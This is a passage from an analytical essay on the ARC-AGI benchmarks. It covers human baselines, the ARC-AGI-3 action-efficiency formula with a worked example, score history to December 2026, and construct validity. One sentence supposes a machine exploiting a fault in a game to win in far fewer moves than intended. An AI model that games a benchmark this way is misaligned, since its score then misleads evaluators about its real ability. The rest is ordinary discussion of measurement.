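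The system and the people also have to be compared on the same number of attempts. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, people solved 47.8% of the evaluation tasks on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. A model that gets two attempts should be compared with the 60.2% figure.

ARC Prize says that people and AI received identical information in ARC-AGI-3, but the conditions differed. People saw a coloured picture, while ARC Prize's technical documentation describes the AI's input as a grid of numbers from 0 to 15. People had to stop after 30 minutes, whereas a model has to stop after a set number of moves. A tester could measure the effect of the time limit by letting a second group of people play without one.

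*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, recommends stating the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the tester recruited them and what resources they had. It also recommends stating any differences between the human and AI tests, which would be useful in reports on general intelligence too.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The same human data can give very different scores, depending on whether the score describes a typical person or a group. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, an average person solved 64% of the evaluation tasks, but 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried them.

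ARC Prize's ranking has mixed different kinds of human score. It listed people at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which makes the second test look slightly easier. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the 98% was the score of one person who tried all 100 private tasks, while the 100% meant that at least two people had solved each task, or at least part of it. The post estimates from a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper that people solved at most 53% of the semi-private tasks they tried. A system that scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore far below people or slightly above them, depending on the figure used.

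The 100% for ARC-AGI-3 is also a group result, because a game qualified if two of its ten testers finished it. ARC Prize has published results for the 25 public games, some of which had more than ten players. People finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80 and 2 of 14 finished bp35.

*VISTA* (2026) describes the baseline for scoring machines as the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, which excludes people who failed. If four or five people complete a level, the baseline is the third-lowest action count. Fewer people complete the harder levels. At least ten people completed the first level of sp80, but only two completed the sixth, so the baseline there would be the higher of their two counts.

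Forum user momom2 called the comparison between people at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get a striking result. momom2 objected that people score 100% by definition and that the paper doesn't analyse how many of them fail. ARC Prize has since published results for each public game, which partly answers the second objection. The first is still valid, because people would score well below 100% in some games if they were scored as machines are. Based on the levels each player completed in sp80, the 12 people would average at most 35% under the machine scoring rules, even if they had wasted no moves.

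It would be fairer to score every participant, including those who failed, with the same formula as the machine, and publish all the scores. *Tycho* (2026) makes a similar comparison by ranking an AI agent among the recorded human plays of each game, first by levels completed and then, for ties, by number of actions.

### The ARC-AGI-3 formula

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, meaning how few moves a system needs compared with people. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the machine took, the score for a completed level is

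$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores 0. For a game with n levels, of which the machine completes the first k, the score is

$$\text{Game score} = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n},\ \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \dots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}\right)$$

The final score is the average over all games.

The designers compare actions level by level because some levels are much longer than others. If they added up the actions for a whole game, one long level could outweigh several short ones.

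Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error more heavily. A machine that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, whereas the plain ratio would give it 50%. A machine that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

The limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky level from dominating the result. Suppose people need 20 actions and a machine finds a fault in the game that lets it win in 2. Without the limit, the squared ratio of 100 would outweigh every other level.

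Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes pass the first one by chance, while the last ones require everything the player has learned in the game. The first term in the game score caps the score for an unfinished game. A machine that completes four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, however quickly it plays them.

*ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the limit. Its equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 1.32, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. Under ARC Prize's current rules, a level can receive at most 1.15. *OPINE-World* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which both describe the official scoring program, also apply the limit after squaring, and the formula above does the same. A machine therefore gets the maximum score for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

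### A worked example

Suppose a game has five levels, and the machine completes four of them.

| Level | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **15** | **7.03** |

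The score is 7.03 / 15, or about 47%, which is under the cap of 67%. Of the 53 percentage points the machine lost, 33 came from failing the last level, 15 from slow play on level three and 5 from level two.

The limit makes no difference here, because the machine never beat the baseline. A second machine might complete all five levels, again needing 40 actions on level three but using far fewer than people on the others. It would score (12 × 1.15 + 0.75) / 15, or 97%, whereas the equation printed in the paper would give it 100%.

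Before April 2026, the same machine would have scored only 85%, because the limit was 1.0 and fast levels could not make up for a slow one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records the increase to 1.15 and a change in the baseline, which had been the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed the baseline after finding a level in which an early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky player could set a standard that others could not meet.

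A system can score 100% even if it is slower than people on one level, because extra credit from other levels can make up for it. If the second machine had needed 25 actions on level three, it would have scored 100% despite using a quarter more actions than people on that level. ARC Prize's statement that 100% now means matching or beating the human baseline on every level is therefore not quite right.

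Scores from before and after the change are hard to compare. *Workspace Optimization* reports that the foundation also released new versions of fifteen games on the same day, and that their baselines rose by 11% in total. Because of the squaring, an 11% higher baseline raises a level's score by about 24% for a machine that plays as before and stays under the limit.

### Counting moves, solved tasks, money or computing

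The simplest alternative is to count the levels or games the machine completed. In the first example, the machine completed 80% of the levels but none of the games, and its official score was 47%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a real agent that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, or 78%, but scored 59.4%. The agent used fewer actions than people on most of the levels it cleared, so the lower score is probably due mainly to the levels it missed. Levels at the end of a game carry the most weight.

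Counting solved levels is easy to understand, but it gives the same credit to a machine that works out the rules and one that stumbles on the answer after thousands of moves. Counting actions distinguishes the two. It also fits Chollet's definition of intelligence, because each move gives the player some experience of the game. ARC Prize defends counting actions by arguing that the number of actions measures how much experience a system needed, while cost measures how much computation it used.

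A count of actions leaves out everything a system does between moves, because the official rules don't count reasoning or tool calls. A machine could write a simulation of the game, search a million routes in it and then make one move, and it would have used only one action. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) says that restarting a level does count. The count also leaves out anything the system learned before the test, so a machine trained on similar games would look like a fast learner.

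The limit on extra credit also hides differences between the best systems. *Tycho* describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 public levels in 6,641 actions and scored 100%. A system that took several hundred more actions could have scored the same. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the harness that preserved its reasoning, used an average of 52% fewer actions per level than the baseline and beat it on 96% of levels. Its official score of 98.6% doesn't show how far ahead of people it was.

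*Witness* (2026) also reports results without the limit and a comparison with the fewest actions that could solve each puzzle. That minimum doesn't depend on which people took part. But nobody can expect to reach it on a first try, because a new player has to use some moves to learn how the game works.

Measuring cost in money is useful to a buyer, but comparing a system's cost with a person's is difficult. Astra's best run cost about 27 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid its testers, before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a person's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game at electricity prices. By that measure, Astra cost about 500,000 times as much as a person, but the comparison is misleading because a model's price covers much more than electricity. On ARC-AGI-2, people cost more than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.2. ARC Prize paid them roughly $8 per test grid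 attempted, including the fee for attending, while GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task.

Prices also reflect business decisions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* notes that a million tokens of output cost $15 from GPT-5.4 and $30 from GPT-5.5. If both models solved a game with the same amount of text, GPT-5.5 would look half as efficient, whether or not it used more computation. Counting tokens removes the effect of price, but a large model still does more calculation per token than a small one. Counting the calculations directly would be better, but outsiders rarely have the information to do so.

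ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost and does not combine them. Combining them would require deciding how many dollars a saved move is worth, and a research laboratory would give a different answer from a person who wants a cheap household robot.

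## What a high score does and does not establish

Suppose a household robot makes coffee in all twenty unfamiliar kitchens of a fair, carefully scored test. Concluding from this that the robot could also learn to iron shirts is justified only if robots that cope with unfamiliar kitchens usually cope with other new jobs too, and if a robot that couldn't learn new jobs would have failed the test. The ARC-AGI series is a good case for checking both conditions because scores on all three versions have risen from low to high.

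### ARC-AGI scores from 2020 to December 2026

The December 2026 scores in the table come from Faisal's report on the results the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December. The commercial models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 all come from the standard harness.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner (brute-force search) | About 20% |
| | Early 2024 | Best system | About 34% |
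| | 2024 | Competition winner (the ARChitects) | 53.5% |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Competition winner (NVARC) | 24.03% |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| | December 2026 | Competition winner (Fields Model) | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
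| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| | December 2026 | Competition winner (Tufa Labs) | 72.56% |

Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competes as Fields Model, won the first grand prize of the series. Nobody has yet claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

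Each version of ARC-AGI stayed difficult for less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and o3 came close to human scores five years later. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on it 15 months later. ARC-AGI-3 stayed difficult for about six months when models used a harness that preserves reasoning, though it still distinguishes between the leading models when they use the standard harness.

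The results table from ARC Prize shows saturation on ARC-AGI-1, where ten models tie at exactly 98.5%. Seven of them also have ARC-AGI-3 scores, which range from 35% to 100%.

### Whether a score predicts success on other tasks

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Nobody can observe general ability directly, so researchers have to check a test's validity indirectly, for example by seeing whether its scores predict performance on other new tasks.

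In ARC Prize's table, 19 models have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.89, where 1 would mean the models rank in the same order on both tests. This is encouraging because the tests have different formats. However, the table does not name the harness used for each ARC-AGI-3 score, and differences between harnesses could distort the order.

A third factor could also produce such a correlation. Newer and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so two tests may rank models alike even if they measure different abilities. A researcher can allow for this with a partial correlation:

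$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here x and y are the two tests, and z is the third factor, such as the computation used to train each model. If each test had a correlation of 0.9 with training computation, the correlation of 0.89 between the tests would shrink to (0.89 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.42, after controlling for computation. Outsiders rarely know how much computation a developer used, so they can't do this calculation reliably for current models.

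The same problem affects the correlation of 0.76 that Hernández-Orallo found between scores on the new C-test and Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

Two tests can rank models similarly overall and still rank the strongest ones differently. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% compared with 90.4%). On ARC-AGI-3, however, Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

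GPT-5.6 Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score was a poor guide to its other abilities. OpenAI points out that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. The test conditions explain part of the low score, but even with its reasoning preserved, the model scored only 38.3% on the public games. A model can be very capable in some fields and still do badly at learning small, unfamiliar games.

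### Whether ARC-AGI signalled major advances

ARC Prize (2025) makes a stronger claim about prediction, that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to pinpoint the moment in late 2024 when AI moved beyond memorisation. Some good evidence supports this. Chollet and colleagues report that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed at around 34%. Scores then jumped when new methods arrived, so they probably reflected something other than model size.

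But two different methods raised the scores that year. The ARChitects used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the examples in each puzzle. OpenAI's o3 reasoned step by step before answering. The foundation reasonably treats both as ways of adapting during the test, but no one could tell from the scores alone which method would matter more outside the puzzles.

Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, also applies the claim to the second version. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), he argued that ARC reveals gaps in AI's abilities before it is commercially useful to close them. By this account, ARC-AGI-2 saturated when models that could work as coding agents appeared in November and December 2025.

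Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were rising while coding agents became useful, but the test was far from saturated. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model, at 37.6%. The best system built around a commercial model reached 54%.

Knoop predicted in advance that high scores on ARC-AGI-3 would signal that agents could work effectively in open-ended domains they had not seen before. Such a prediction is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. To test it, a researcher could draw 50 jobs at random from fields unrelated to games and have models attempt them. Knoop's claim would gain support if ARC-AGI-3 scores predicted success on those jobs better than the models' release dates did.

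### Solving the puzzles without general ability

The other way to check construct validity is to see whether a system that clearly lacks the ability can still score high. Several researchers have built small systems for ARC's grid puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million weights. It starts with a guess at the output grid and revises it up to 16 times. According to Chollet and colleagues, it scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that reached almost the same score after training from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card.

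According to Vakde, so little training is enough partly because every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The designers intended this, because they wanted the training puzzles to cover all the core knowledge a solver needs. But it means a solver can succeed by recombining familiar concepts without learning new ones.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that account for the examples, guided by built-in detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. A second version rediscovered known equations in physics and biology from noisy measurements, so the method is useful beyond puzzles, but people had to adapt it for that purpose.

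| System | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 weights | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million weights | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's network | Small | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | No neural network | Not given | 13.33% |
| Network trained from scratch, 2026 | 76 million weights | Not given | 35.69% |

The last result in the table matters most for construct validity. A network with 76 million weights scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, only two points below Opus 4.5, which can also write software and hold a conversation. A score in that range therefore doesn't establish whether a system can do anything besides solve grid puzzles.

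### The competition systems of 2026

Scores near 90% seem harder to reach with a small, specialised network. Frieder's competition system, which scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, starts from an open language model with 176 billion weights. To fit the model onto four graphics chips, the system removes some of the model's parts and stores the rest at lower precision. Several agents then write and test programs for each puzzle separately, and another component checks and revises their answers.

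The leading approach to ARC-AGI-3 also changed. Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview contest with StochasticGoose, the small network that predicted which actions would change the picture, scoring 12.58%. By June 2026 the lab was leading the full competition with The Duck, which ARC Prize describes as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs won the competition in December with a score of 72.56%.

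These results show that a model small enough to run offline can solve most of the tasks with the right system around it. They are weaker evidence that the model could handle a different kind of task, because people spent months designing these systems for the ARC formats. Frieder attributes the high scores to many design and training choices, not to any single component. Such a score therefore partly reflects the engineers' skill.

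### Why the scores rose so fast

A test may saturate quickly because AI systems became more generally capable, because developers prepared them for this type of task, or because the test was too narrow from the start. All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

If general ability grew, the same models should also have improved at tasks unlike ARC, and they clearly did in mathematics. Faisal reports that in its December announcement the foundation cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations. The foundation argued that this work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, which are acquiring goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

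The proofs are strong evidence of reasoning ability but weaker evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that reasoning models do best when their training covers a field well and they can get exact feedback on their answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, because models are trained on a great deal of it and a computer can check each step of a formal proof.

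Some evidence comes from a test closer to ARC-AGI-3. derekjames reports in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was the first model to complete a text-based dungeon with the author's harness. In one puzzle, the model had to guess what a crank did and test the guess. However, this is only one game, and the author had adjusted the harness the night before.

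If developers prepared for ARC-AGI-3, their models should improve more on it than on similar tests they were not aiming at. Results on Witness, the private set of puzzle games, roughly fit that prediction. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 1.4% for Opus 4.8, but improved far less on Witness. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre.

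Kamradt replied that the weak result on one unusual game might be an isolated case. He noted that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. The comparison with Fable 5 also weakens the case that Opus 5 was prepared for ARC-AGI-3. The two models tied on Witness, but Opus 5 led Anthropic's Fable-class models by only about ten points on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize put them at around 20%.

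Ning later said that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller. He expects interactive puzzles to develop as coding did. Models first saturated simple coding benchmarks such as HumanEval, then learned from harder and more varied problems until they became useful coding agents. If he is right, preparing for one type of task can eventually produce a broad ability, as long as the practice becomes varied enough.

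The third explanation is that the test was too narrow. If so, systems without broad ability should do well on it. The small networks reached the middle range of scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without such ability. The evidence is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because its designers tightened their checks after StochasticGoose succeeded in the preview.

In another way, ARC-AGI-3 did turn out to be narrower than its designers hoped. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to keep using far more actions than people even after they could finish the games. The score therefore depends mostly on how many games a model works out, and much less on how quickly it learns.

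Preparation and a narrow format probably explain much of the progress on ARC-AGI-2. Real growth in ability more plausibly explains a large part of the progress on ARC-AGI-3, because models from several companies improved on hidden games that differ in kind from the public ones. The size of that part is unclear because outsiders don't know how many similar games the developers used for training.

A tester could learn more by building a test in an unannounced format and running each new model on it for a year before publishing anything about it. Any improvement during that year could not come from preparation for that format. If scores rose much faster after publication, the difference would give a rough estimate of the effect of preparation.

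### Why a perfect score is not proof

The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI. It repeated this in September, when it called Astra's results meaningful progress but did not claim that the model was AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The benchmark's games, which have fixed goals and predictable rules, cover only a small part of those skills.

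This caution is right, but it is hard to reconcile with some of the foundation's other statements. In its earlier analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize wrote that the games make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks. In September it wrote that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. If the September statement is correct, the scores below 1% in March were also weak evidence about how well agents could do real work.

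A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge compared the test to Karl Popper's view of science, in which evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. On this view, a low score shows that a model lacks human-level intelligence, but a score of 100% shows nothing.

The first half holds only if the test conditions are fair and people can do the tasks. The second half goes too far because, as with Jilk's challenges, a high score makes general ability more likely unless systems without general ability score as high just as often.

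### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. The motive, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, is that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. The foundation has also been considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version makes further improvements.

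Recent results in mathematics make the claim about humans harder to defend. The foundation describes those results as AI working exhaustively through problems that people had already formalised. AI may still lag behind people in thinking of the problem in the first place, but a test designer would have to turn this distinction into tasks that can be scored fairly.

Invention is also harder to test than the abilities that earlier versions tested. A grid puzzle has one right answer and a game has a clear win, but somebody has to judge whether an idea is new and useful. The human baseline may be low, because most people rarely invent anything. If ordinary people failed the tasks too, an AI system's failure would not show that it fell short of them. Test designers could avoid this problem by asking for small inventions that many people can manage, such as a game that strangers want to play again.

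### Whether new versions move the goal

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article on that model's low ARC-AGI-3 score, raised the possibility that the benchmark's results would matter little once models had better memory. Less than two months later, better memory brought GPT-6 Astra close to a perfect score.

A more serious charge is that each time AI systems master one version of the test, the foundation introduces a harder one and says that AGI has not arrived, so it seems that no result could change its answer.

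The timing does not support the simplest form of this charge. The foundation had already spent six months building ARC-AGI-3 by December 2025, when the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 54%. It was working on ARC-AGI-4 while the best models still scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. It also had reasons other than rising scores to change the format. For example, Kamradt told Push to Talk that static benchmarks cannot capture interactive intelligence.

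*ARC-AGI-3* answers the charge by saying that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and human-level intelligence, which changes as AI improves. The individual tests change, but Chollet set a fixed goal in December 2024, before either later version came out. He said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

This is a good reply, because Chollet announced the goal in advance and AI systems could in principle reach it. But whether they appear to have reached it depends on how hard people look for such tasks. A determined designer might still find one odd task that AI systems fail long after they can do nearly everything else, and a designer with little time or money might give up too early.

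The goal would be easier to measure as a proportion. Several independent teams could each propose 50 new kinds of task that ordinary people can learn in 20 minutes, and confirm this with human testers before trying any AI system. They would then publish the share of tasks that the leading models fail. If that share fell from 40% one year to 5% a few years later, the gap between people and AI systems would clearly be closing, even if some tasks remained that only people could do.
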